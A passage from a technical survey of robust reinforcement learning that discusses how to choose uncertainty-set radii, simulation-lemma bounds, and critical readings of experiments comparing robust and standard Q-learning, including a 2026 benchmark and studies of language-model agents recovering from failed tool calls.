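The multilevel estimate must be modified for total variation and Wasserstein sets. As before, the average batch size is finite only if the probability $p$ of the lowest level exceeds 1/2. But where the worst case has a kink, the correction at each level shrinks only as one over the square root of the batch size, so the variance is finite only if $p<1/2$. *Finite-Sample Analysis* therefore sets $p=1/2$ and caps the level. With a cap of 10, an update uses 12 next states per pair on average. The cap introduces a small bias, which halves each time the cap is raised by two levels. The paper uses the capped estimate to give the first finite-sample bound for evaluating a fixed policy, also of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

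In the actor-critic method of Xu and colleagues, the critic estimates the relative values and average reward of the current policy $\pi_k$, and from these its robust Q-function $\hat Q$. The actor then chooses new action probabilities $x$ in each state to maximise

$$\zeta_k\sum_a x(a)\,\hat Q(s,a)-\|x-\pi_k(\cdot|s)\|_2^2.$$

The weight $\zeta_k$ grows geometrically, so later updates come close to simply taking the best action. The number of policy updates grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, but it also grows with $\omega$, a ratio that measures how much more often the optimal policy visits a state than another policy does. At $\omega=1{,}000$, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the gap to the optimum takes about 2,300 updates. The whole method uses on the order of $M/\varepsilon^2$ transitions for contamination and $M^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the other two sets. Every policy, including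 random ones, must be able to reach all states and must not cycle through them with a fixed period.

### Compared with a discount factor close to 1

An engineer can instead solve a robust discounted problem with a large $\gamma$. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes: Minimax-Optimal Learning via Plug-in Reductions*, show how well this can work for total variation. Let $B_0$ and $B_\sigma$ be the spans of the nominal and robust relative values, or 1 if that is larger. Their method estimates the kernel by counting and, in most cases, solves the robust problem with

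$$\gamma=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{3B_\sigma}.$$

For $B_\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives $\gamma=0.9993$. A smaller $\gamma$ would make the approximation to the average reward less accurate, while a larger one would amplify the sampling error. A second version sets $\gamma$ from the data when the spans are unknown.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the nominal problem has an optimal policy whose robust average reward is within $\sigma B_0$ of the best. For the machine this is 0.083, exactly the difference between 0.83 and 0.75. If a loss of that size is acceptable, standard training is enough. For higher accuracy, their method needs

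$$\frac{M\,(\min\{B_0,B_\sigma\}+\sigma B_\sigma^2)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, and no method can do better in general, up to constants and logarithms.

Robustness adds the second term, which is large only if the radius varies between state-action pairs. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) proves that the span is at most $1/\sigma$ when all pairs have the same radius. In that case, $\sigma B_\sigma^2$ is at most $B_\sigma$, and the whole bound is at most of order $M/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)$.

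Lu and colleagues also make much weaker assumptions. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius makes the best robust average reward the same from every starting state, even if the nominal process splits into separate parts. Their method uses $\gamma=1-1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples per pair, so the designer needn't know the span, but the bound rises to $MB_\sigma^2/(p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. For KL sets, the radius must be below $\log\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}$, and the span can grow exponentially with the number of states. With $p_{\min}=0.1$ and five states, it can exceed 11,000.

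Both of these discounted methods store an estimate of the whole kernel. The direct methods of Wang, Xu and their colleagues store only a table of values, don't require choosing a discount factor $\gamma$, and estimate the average reward itself. Their drawbacks are the mixing conditions, the unknown constants and the need for a generative model.

Discounted Q-learning with redirected next states also saves memory, and it can learn from a single trajectory. But its bound grows with the cube of the effective horizon, which must be of order $B_\sigma/\varepsilon$ here. Estimating the robust average reward to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ transitions, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the direct method. The direct method is better when the process mixes quickly and the radius is small. The discounted method is safer if mixing is slow or unknown, because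 its contraction doesn't depend on the process.

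## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

Every algorithm so far, for both discounted and average reward, takes the radius of the uncertainty set as an input. A policy's robust value is its minimum expected return over the set, so the policy will achieve at least that expected return after deployment if the deployment kernel lies in the set. The robust value alone gives no guarantee for kernels outside it. A larger radius makes the set more likely to contain the deployment kernel but lowers the guaranteed return.

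### What a small error can cost

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every transition distribution in the deployment kernel $P$ is within $\sigma$ of the simulator's in total variation. Let $V$ and $V'$ be the values of one fixed policy under $P^0$ and $P$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

$$V-V'=\gamma(P^0-P)V+\gamma P(V-V').$$

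No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting $\sigma$ of the probability changes an expected value by at most $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma D$. Hence $D\le\gamma\sigma/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, or

$$D\le\frac{\gamma\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it overstates the damage. The argument lets every step misdirect a fresh $\sigma$ of the probability, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. After $t$ steps the overlap is still at least $(1-\sigma)^t$, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most $1-(1-\sigma)^t$. Summing over time gives

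$$D\le\frac1{1-\gamma}-\frac1{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}.$$

A two-state process attains this bound. In the simulator, a machine earns 1 per step forever. In deployment, it breaks with probability $\sigma$ at every step and earns nothing afterwards. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$, its value falls from 100 to 50.3. The simulation lemma allows a loss of 99, almost all of the machine's original value. The table gives the machine's value in deployment as a share of its value in the simulator.

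| $\sigma$ | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 9% | 1% |

Half the value is lost at $\sigma=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so even a radius that seems small can remove much of the value when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a 2026 paper on training simulators, concludes that because such bounds are tight, improvements have to come from how the simulator learns, not from sharper analysis.

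The bound also gives a weak guarantee when the deployment kernel is outside the uncertainty set. Let $B(\sigma)$ be the bound's right-hand side. If the deployment kernel is up to $\sigma+\tau$ away from $P^0$, some kernel in the total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ is within $\tau$ of it, so the return is at least the robust value minus $B(\tau)$. If the designer planned for a failure probability of 0.01 and the real one is 0.02, this formula guarantees a return of only 0.5, although the machine's actual expected return is still 33.6.

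Lobel and Parr bound the loss of the simulator's optimal policy, relative to the best policy in the deployment environment, by $2B(\sigma)$. The robust optimal policy has a smaller bound, $B(2\sigma)$, because its return in deployment is at least the worst-case value of the best deployment policy, and any two kernels in the set are at most $2\sigma$ apart. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$ the bounds are 99.5 and 66.4, both too large to be reassuring.

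### The charge of over-pessimism

If the machine really does break with probability 0.01 per step, a robust value of 50.3 is exactly right. But it can be too pessimistic when the same reward depends on many states. Suppose the machine cycles through 100 states and earns 1 in each. A rectangular set of radius 0.01 still gives 50.3, but the worst case now requires the simulator to be wrong about all 100 transitions at once, each by the full 0.01 and in the most harmful direction. If only one of the 100 transitions can fail, the value is at least 98.4 from any starting state.

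Errors in different states can also cancel. Suppose a robot alternates between steps uphill and downhill and receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls. In the simulator it falls with probability 0.01 on either kind of step, so its value is 50.3. The designer doesn't know exactly where the robot's weight sits. Moving the weight forward makes falls less likely uphill and more likely downhill by the same amount, at most 0.01. Whatever the true position, the robot's value is at least 49.9. A rectangular set allows the weight to be in a different position for each kind of step, so in the worst case the robot falls with probability 0.02 on every step and its value is 33.6.

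### Less pessimistic sets and what they cost

The obvious remedy is a set that couples the states, but computing with such sets is hard. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. We can think of the states as towns on a road map, with a reward of 1 for each visit to the home town. Nature may choose any transition probabilities that use existing roads, provided that the probabilities leading into each town also sum to 1. This last condition couples the towns. In the worst case, each return home is delayed as long as possible, and the longest delay would come from a tour that visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case value therefore also determines whether the map has such a tour, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

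*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the worst-case value is NP-hard even to approximate for general uncertainty sets. Robust Q-learning relies on a contracting robust Bellman operator, and according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), non-rectangular sets have none. But the statistically best sets are often non-rectangular ellipsoids that couple the states, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out. That paper offers a method with a global optimality guarantee and a faster one that evaluates policies only approximately, with an error that grows the further the set is from rectangular.

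Several compromises still allow dynamic programming. In an *s-rectangular* set, nature must choose the transition probabilities for all actions in a state before seeing the agent's action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes the resulting policies as generally less conservative, but this doesn't help the machine or the robot, which have only one action per state. In an *r-rectangular* set, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few uncertain ones that all states share. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case over such a set as over its rectangular extension, in which nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for all the non-rectangular sets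 known to permit dynamic programming, and concludes that this undermines the reason for introducing them.

Another option is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which allows at most $k$ departures from the nominal kernel in any run. The machine's value is 99.0 with one departure, 90.9 with ten and 56.9 with a hundred. The value table needs $k+1$ copies of every state, one for each number of departures so far. The agent also has to know that number, and Grand-Clément objects that an agent that sees only states usually can't. For example, it can't detect a departure that happens to do no harm.

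A designer can optimise the average value over plausible models instead of the worst case. If the machine's failure probability is either 0 or 0.01, with equal odds, its average value is 75.1. Averaging the kernels first gives a failure probability of 0.005 and a value of only 66.9, so the average value can't be computed from a single ordinary Bellman equation on the original states. The *percentile criterion* lies between the average and the worst case. It maximises the return that a policy reaches with, say, 95% probability over the plausible models. This is also NP-hard, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates it with rectangular sets.

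*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) changes the shape of the uncertainty set during training. The set contains physical parameters, such as friction, instead of probabilities. At each sampled transition, the algorithm computes how sensitive the next state's value is to each parameter and stretches the set in the sensitive directions. In the paper's example of a particle moving towards a target, sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.6 to friction along two axes turn a circle into an ellipse with those half-widths. The penalty is still local, so friction can differ from one state to the next, and the designer still chooses the overall scale. The convergence theorem requires $\gamma$ plus a multiple of this scale to be at most 1, so the scale must be small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

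### Ways to set the radius

Data from the deployment environment, unlike samples from the simulator, allow a statistical guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that if a set built from these data contains the deployment kernel with 95% probability, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability. For the machine, 299 steps without a failure rule out a failure probability above 0.01 at 95% confidence. Ruling it out for all 64 state-action pairs, with a standard correction for multiple tests, takes 712 failure-free steps per pair, or about 46,000 in all.

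Confidence regions are also larger than they need to be. The guarantee only has to hold for the return, so a set that misses the true kernel can still give a valid lower bound, for instance if the true kernel differs from those in the set only in ways that help the agent. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use prior knowledge and Bayesian inference to optimise the size and position of the sets, and get better solutions with the same guarantee. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, however, that even optimised Bayesian credible regions can be suboptimal for the percentile criterion.

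One can choose the radius of the uncertainty set and the amount of data together. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026), a smaller radius tightens the bound on the policy's loss but lowers the confidence that the bound holds. The paper derives a sample size and a radius that together achieve a chosen error and confidence.

A few trials in the deployment environment test the policy directly, whatever is wrong with the simulator. Roy and colleagues, for example, chose the size of their sets by a line search. But the results are noisy. If the machine's real failure probability is 0.01, the return of a single run has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 29. With ten runs for each of two radii, only a difference of at least about 25 points could be distinguished from chance. Choosing the best of several candidates also favours lucky ones, so the chosen candidate's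 average needs checking with fresh runs.

Cross-validation can be used to choose the radius from recorded data instead of new trials. The designer estimates a nominal kernel from one part of the deployment records, trains a policy at each of several radii, and scores each policy on a kernel estimated from the rest. The scores show how large the radius should be to protect against estimation error. They don't account for rare failures missing from all the records or changes that happen after the records end.

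Domain knowledge can cover such cases. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the set from a few plausible kernels, such as those for different levels of customer demand, and includes all their mixtures. The designer then needs no radius, because the differences between the kernels determine the set's size. With a ball, the designer has to convert the knowledge into a radius, which depends on the distance measure. If a failure has probability 0.01 in the simulator and could be twice as likely in reality, the radius must be 0.01 for total variation, 0.0101 for chi-square and 0.0039 for KL.

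### Radii that the theory allows

The radius an application needs may be too large for the convergence theorems. If the smallest positive transition probability, $p_{\min}$, is 0.01, the limit for the batch methods of Wang and colleagues is a KL radius of 0.00042, which lets a failure probability of 0.01 rise to only 0.013. Jiao and Li criticise this restriction for limiting where the algorithm applies, and their own method for total variation has no such limit. The guarantee for the ℓ2 ball is similarly restrictive.

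A KL radius can also be so large that the nominal probabilities no longer matter. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that nature can make any possible next state certain once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, which is about 4.6 for $p_{\min}=0.01$. The agent then plans for the worst path that has any chance of occurring. They also prove that learning with a radius below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$ requires no more samples than standard learning, up to constants and logarithms.

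### Measured effects of the radius

Recent experiments outside tabular Q-learning give some idea of how much the choice matters. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot from recorded data with radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, on a scale specific to its learned model. A small radius was enough at a test noise level of 0.05, but at 0.2 a radius of 1 did poorly and a radius of 20 or 50 restored performance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), a controller's running cost fell steadily as the radius increased to its best value, while very small radii gave the same controller as no robustness.

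Too large a radius also does harm. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) studies how an investor should divide money between assets. It computes a radius from the data and then scales it up. The investor's shortfall relative to one who knows the true model changed little at moderate radii but grew at larger ones.

The best radius may also change over time. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a model to predict the radius for a portfolio from the state of the market. The learned radius grew in volatile periods. Returns were slightly higher than with a fixed radius when the portfolio was falling from a peak, but each market regime had only 129 test observations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

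A range of radii should work about equally well if the policy changes less than its value does as the radius varies. In the chain of Li and colleagues, which has a hundred risky moves on the left and a safe reward on the right, a total variation radius of about 0.0001 is enough to make the agent go right, and every larger radius gives the same policy. An engineer can therefore train at several radii and compare the policies before choosing one. Where the policies agree, the radius affects only the return the engineer can promise.

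## Experiments comparing robust and standard methods

Both papers that introduced robust Q-learning report that it did better than standard Q-learning after training in an inaccurate simulator. These experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents trained in a noisier environment than they were tested in, and nobody checked whether a smaller discount factor would have worked as well. A much larger benchmark from October 2026 tests agents under harder conditions than in training, but it contains no tabular Q-learning, SARSA or TD learning.

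### Ten comparisons from 2017

Roy and colleagues used tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice, in Taxi it picks up and delivers a passenger, and in CartPole and InvertedPendulum it keeps a pole upright. After each action during training, the simulator moved the agent to a random state with probability $p$, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.3. The test environment had no such jumps.

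Roy and colleagues implemented robust versions of all three algorithms, but their ten published comparisons all concern Q-learning. Each comparison plots the reward over time and, for every amount $a$, the share of runs that earned at least $a$. The second plot is useful because a method with a good average can still have many disastrous runs. They conclude that the robust algorithm improves performance, but they give no numerical scores or table of averages.

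Roy and colleagues chose the radius by a line search with tenfold cross-validation and compared the best robust model with the standard one. On FrozenLake and Acrobot, another control task, the average score varied erratically as the radius grew, which they attributed to the small number of runs. If ten radii were equally good, the best of their ten measured scores would on average lie 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The standard algorithm had only one candidate, so its score would get no such boost. They don't say whether the final comparison used fresh runs.

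They expected the robust algorithm's advantage to grow with $p$ as long as the ℓ2 ball stayed inside the probability simplex, and to shrink once the ball extended outside it. But a ball that stays inside is too small to contain the test environment. On the 4×4 FrozenLake grid with $p=0.1$, every next state has a training probability of at least $0.1/16$, so the ball stays inside the simplex up to a radius of about 0.0065. In the test environment, a move typically leads to one of three squares with probability 1/3 each. That distribution is 0.052 from the training distribution, about eight times that radius.

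The constant-penalty result makes the reported improvement harder to explain. With one ball for all state-action pairs, robust and standard Q-learning end up with the same policy in a process that never ends. Gym tasks do end, but in the balancing tasks this makes no difference. The agent earns 1 per step until the pole falls, so subtracting a constant $c$ below 1 from every reward just multiplies all values by $1-c$. If $x$ is the discounted penalty computed from the standard values, the robust equation has a solution with

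$$c=\frac{x}{1+x},$$

which is below 1 at any radius. The greedy policy for this solution is the standard one.

Six of the ten comparisons use balancing tasks. The line search over a single size suggests that all state-action pairs shared one uncertainty ball. If so, any difference between the robust and standard methods in those six comparisons comes from something other than the robust optimum, possibly unfinished training, chance or the time limit on episodes.

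### Thirty runs per algorithm in 2021

Wang and Zou tested their Q-learning algorithm for the contamination set on the 4×4 FrozenLake grid, CartPole and Taxi. They also trained with uniformly random jumps and tested without them. During training, the behaviour policy picked every action with equal probability. They ran each algorithm 30 times and plotted the discounted reward with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs.

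In the reported experiments, robust Q-learning earned much more overall, and its advantage grew as $p$ and $R$ increased. The results are described only for raising both together, so it is hard to tell whether the larger mismatch or the larger contamination share increased the advantage.

As in the 2017 tests, removing the jumps makes the environment more predictable, while the robust objective prepares the agent for a less favourable one. The test environment is also outside every contamination set with $R$ below 1, so the robust value guarantees nothing about the reward there. In training, every state has a probability of at least $p/S$ of coming next, and a contaminated kernel keeps a share $1-R$ of that probability, whereas in the test most states can't come next at all.

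Random jumps also have the same effect on the standard learner as a smaller discount factor. Let $P$ be the next-state distribution in the test environment and $\bar V$ the plain average of all state values. The expected next-state value in training is

$$(1-p)\,P\cdot V+p\,\bar V.$$

The last term is the same for every state-action pair. In a process that never ends, standard Q-learning in the noisy simulator therefore finds the policy that is optimal in the test environment for a discount factor of $\gamma(1-p)$. By the smaller-discount equivalence, contamination multiplies this discount factor by another $1-R$. The table shows the results for $p=0.1$ and $R=0.2$, along with the step sizes that Wang and Zou used.

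| Task | Discount factor in the test | Standard agent plans with | Robust agent plans with | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.96 | 0.864 | 0.691 | 0.8 |
| CartPole | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.684 | 0.2 |
| Taxi | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.576 | 0.3 |

For CartPole these figures are exact even though episodes end, apart from the effect of the time limit, because every step has the same reward. For FrozenLake and Taxi they are approximate, because the constant terms stop when an episode ends. Compared with the standard agent, the robust agent plans with a discount factor further from the one used in the test in all three tasks, so with fully converged tables one would usually expect it to do no better.

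The Q-tables probably had not converged, because Wang and Zou kept the step sizes constant and the entries therefore never stop fluctuating. If the targets for a state-action pair are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of its entry settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$ times the variance of a single target, where $\eta$ is the step size. At FrozenLake's step size of 0.8, the entry's standard deviation is 82% of a single target's, so the greedy action can depend largely on what happened at the last visit. The figure is 42% for Taxi and 33% for CartPole.

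A shorter horizon can help a learner with such noisy estimates, because errors in distant values carry less weight. This could explain the higher reward without appealing to a worst case. Running standard Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ in the same simulator would test this explanation, but the baselines did not include this or any other smaller discount factor. On FrozenLake the test would probably be decisive. No reward is negative and falling into a hole is worth 0, so if the table starts at zero and the holes count as states, the minimum in the robust update is always 0. The robust algorithm then makes the same updates as standard Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

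None of this means that robust Q-learning fails. The experiments leave open whether its advantage, where there is one, comes from robustness.

### Adversarial training and domain randomisation

An engineer with more control over the simulator has two well-known alternatives, adversarial training and domain randomisation. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, trains an adversary that applies limited forces to a simulated robot and earns reward when the robot does badly. The agent and the adversary train in alternating blocks. Domain randomisation instead draws physical parameters such as gravity or friction at random for each episode, so the agent experiences many versions of the environment.

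| Method | What the simulator must allow | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning for the contamination set | observing transitions | reward under the worst kernel in the set |
| Adversarial training | disturbing the agent at any step | reward against the adversary learned so far |
| Domain randomisation | setting physical parameters for each episode | average reward over the chosen range |

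Optimising for the average case can select a different policy from optimising for the worst case. Suppose one policy earns 100 in half of the simulator's versions and 40 in the rest, while another earns 60 in all of them. Domain randomisation selects the first, which averages 70, while a worst-case objective over the same versions selects the second. Adversarial training also targets the worst case, but reaches it only if the adversary learns to do as much harm as its limits allow.

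Unlike rectangular uncertainty sets, both alternatives let a designer describe errors that stay the same throughout an episode, such as a wrong mass. But robust Q-learning can use data from an environment that nobody can alter, such as a similar machine in another factory.

Wang and Zou compared their algorithm with RARL on Taxi. The adversary in RARL could choose any state as its action. With probability $R$ the environment moved to the chosen state, and otherwise it followed its normal transitions. Each iteration trained the agent by Q-learning against a fixed adversary and then trained the adversary against a fixed agent. In the test, the environment jumped with probability $p$ to the state with the lowest estimated value. Both learners used a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.2.

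Robust Q-learning earned more reward in this test and varied less during training. Unlike the other experiments, this one measures performance under a harmful disturbance, so it fits the robust objective much better. But the disturbance is the one that robust Q-learning assumes and that a perfectly trained RARL adversary would choose. If both methods converged, their policies would have the same robust value, so the result mainly reflects how quickly and steadily each method converges. Robust Q-learning has an advantage here because it computes the adversary's best move by taking a minimum over the table, while RARL has to learn that move by trial and error.

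### A benchmark with 273 settings

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones into one software library and tests them in 273 perturbed settings. Most of the algorithms use neural networks. The tasks include simulated walking robots, a robotic hand that opens a door, mazes and a racing car.

The main comparison covers 20 of the 23 algorithms and 220 settings. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. They trained in the normal environment and tested in the altered one, with a few exceptions such as algorithms that disturb their own training. This procedure is the opposite of the one used in 2017 and 2021, and is much closer to the problem engineers worry about. For a walking robot, the mildest settings change gravity by 10% and the strongest by 40%.

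For most tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or other strong reference. Both groups scored lower in the strongest settings than in the mildest, and the robust algorithms' average lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. This suggests that some of the lead comes from policies that are better whatever the conditions, because protection against change should matter most when the change is large.

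Many robust algorithms extend a standard one, so Chen and colleagues also compared each of these with the standard algorithm it extends. This closer comparison supports the same conclusion. In the table, "online" methods learn by interacting with the environment, and "offline" methods learn from recorded data. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Family | Points above the average of all standard methods | Points above own base algorithm |
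|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changed environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generative model of the environment | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The generative methods have the largest lead over the standard average, but about three quarters of that lead comes from their base algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Online methods gain more from their robust component. Chen and colleagues suggest that recorded data may cover too few of the test conditions. The comparison with base algorithms includes only one to three methods per family, because the others have no standard counterpart in the library.

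A separate set of tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, isolates different kinds of change. Domain-randomised soft actor-critic (SAC) did best when the robot's dynamics changed. SAC is a standard method that learns a policy and its values together and reuses stored transitions. The randomised version trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength each between 90% and 110% of normal. The test also included weaker motors, so the method's designers had partly anticipated the problem. The result shows that randomising the right parameters helps, but it is weaker evidence about errors that nobody anticipated.

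An algorithm's stated purpose was otherwise a poor guide to its strengths. Domain-randomised SAC also led when commands reached the robot late, although it had not trained with delays. ATLA-SA-PPO trains against an adversary that distorts the agent's observations, but it led when actions were distorted as well as when observations were. It trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO, its base algorithm, so longer training may explain part of its advantage.

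Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which they call the strongest online and offline robust methods, with several changes at once. Both fell below half of their normal score. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both test tasks. Delays were the next most harmful change for Hopper, lowering the score by about two thirds. For a robot arm that pushes an object, a displaced goal was the next most harmful, lowering the score by a quarter.

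The library also includes tasks with a safety limit. A domain-randomised version of PPO, whose objective did not include the limit, opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the limit on strain at the robot's joints every time. SPiDR-PPO, which adds a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

### The entry with a worst-case Bellman update

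Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), published by Panaganti and colleagues in 2022, is the method in the benchmark most similar to robust Q-learning. It learns from recorded transitions and replaces the ordinary target with the worst case over a total variation set, computed with a learned dual variable. Some other entries also consider unfavourable transitions, but differently. RAMBO and ROMB, for instance, learn a model of the environment and adjust it to lower the policy's value.

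RFQI belongs to the family of offline methods that change the learning rule, along with ATLA-IQL and RORL, which makes values and actions vary smoothly around recorded states. This family averages 2.9 points above the standard average, the smallest lead of the five families. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how RFQI did. The generative methods, which all build on IQL, are 9.8 points above the standard average but only 2.5 above IQL, so IQL is 7.3 above the standard average. ATLA-IQL is 3.8 points above IQL, which puts it 11.1 above the standard average. For the family to average 2.9, RFQI and RORL together must average about 1.2 points below the standard average.

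So these two averaged slightly below the standard methods and about 8.5 points below IQL. RFQI alone may have done even worse. If RORL is also the strongest offline robust method in the main comparison, it must have scored at least 11.1 points above the standard methods' average, and RFQI at least 13 points below that average. But Chen and colleagues may have chosen RORL only for its results on Hopper.

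A poor score for RFQI wouldn't show that worst-case updates are a bad idea. RFQI has no standard counterpart in the library, so nobody can separate the effect of the worst-case target from that of the rest of the algorithm. It also trained for 500,000 updates, half as many as most offline methods, although with larger batches. However, Chen and colleagues used RFQI's best checkpoint but the last checkpoint for most other algorithms, which favours RFQI.

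The radius may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.5 for Hopper and the door task and to 0.3 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. In an exact tabular problem with a total variation radius of 0.5, the worst-case model can redirect half of all transitions to the worst state. By the earlier bound, $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, the values of any two states differ by at most 2.0 times the largest reward per step. At a radius of 0.3, the limit is 3.3. An agent with such values gives little weight to rewards beyond the next few steps, while a Hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. RFQI's approximations may behave differently, but trying several smaller radii would test the worst-case update more fairly.

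### Language-model agents whose tools fail

Two 2026 papers study the gap between simulator and deployment for language models that use software tools. They provide evidence about mismatch and randomised training, but neither tests robust Q-learning or any other worst-case objective.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) argues that many failures of these agents are familiar from robotics. It cites a study in which users wrote in Chinese instead of English, and the error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its parameters in Chinese where the tool expected English. Here the agent's observations changed but the tools worked as before, so an uncertainty set of transition probabilities would not describe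 the problem.

Changed tool behaviour is closer to a wrong kernel. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 tasks in 22 ways, such as adding typing errors to the request or making tool descriptions misleading. In six of the 22, the agent's first tool call fails with an error, such as a timeout, and the agent has to recover. They tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. Those of known size have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. Failed tool calls lowered accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points on average. Larger models did not reliably cope better. Accuracy fell by 29 points for Qwen3-8B and 38 for Qwen3-32B.

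Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation to a model with 3 billion parameters. They kept an existing reinforcement learning procedure but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. Accuracy over all altered tasks was 46.3%, up from 40.4% with clean training, while accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed about the same. The drop in accuracy caused by failed tool calls shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though none of the altered training examples contained a failed tool call.

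Most of this improvement came from giving up less often. Among 1,194 trials with a failed call, the cleanly trained model ended 380 without trying another call, while the model with randomised training ended about 240 that way. Wrong second calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462. The randomised examples seem to have taught the model to keep trying, which is the right response to a temporary error but would help less if the tool had permanently stopped working.

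The table compares their results for the models before and after reinforcement learning, giving accuracy on clean tasks and after a failed first call.

| Model | Training examples | Clean tasks | After a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | clean | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | clean | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.4% → 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | clean | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
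| Qwen2.5-3B | randomised | 60.8% → 64.3% | 37.1% → 41.2% |

Training on clean examples made all three models better at clean tasks and slightly worse at recovering from errors. The losses were between one and five points, and any one of them could be due to chance. But they fit the usual concern that training in a simulator can make an agent better adapted to the simulator but less prepared for deployment.
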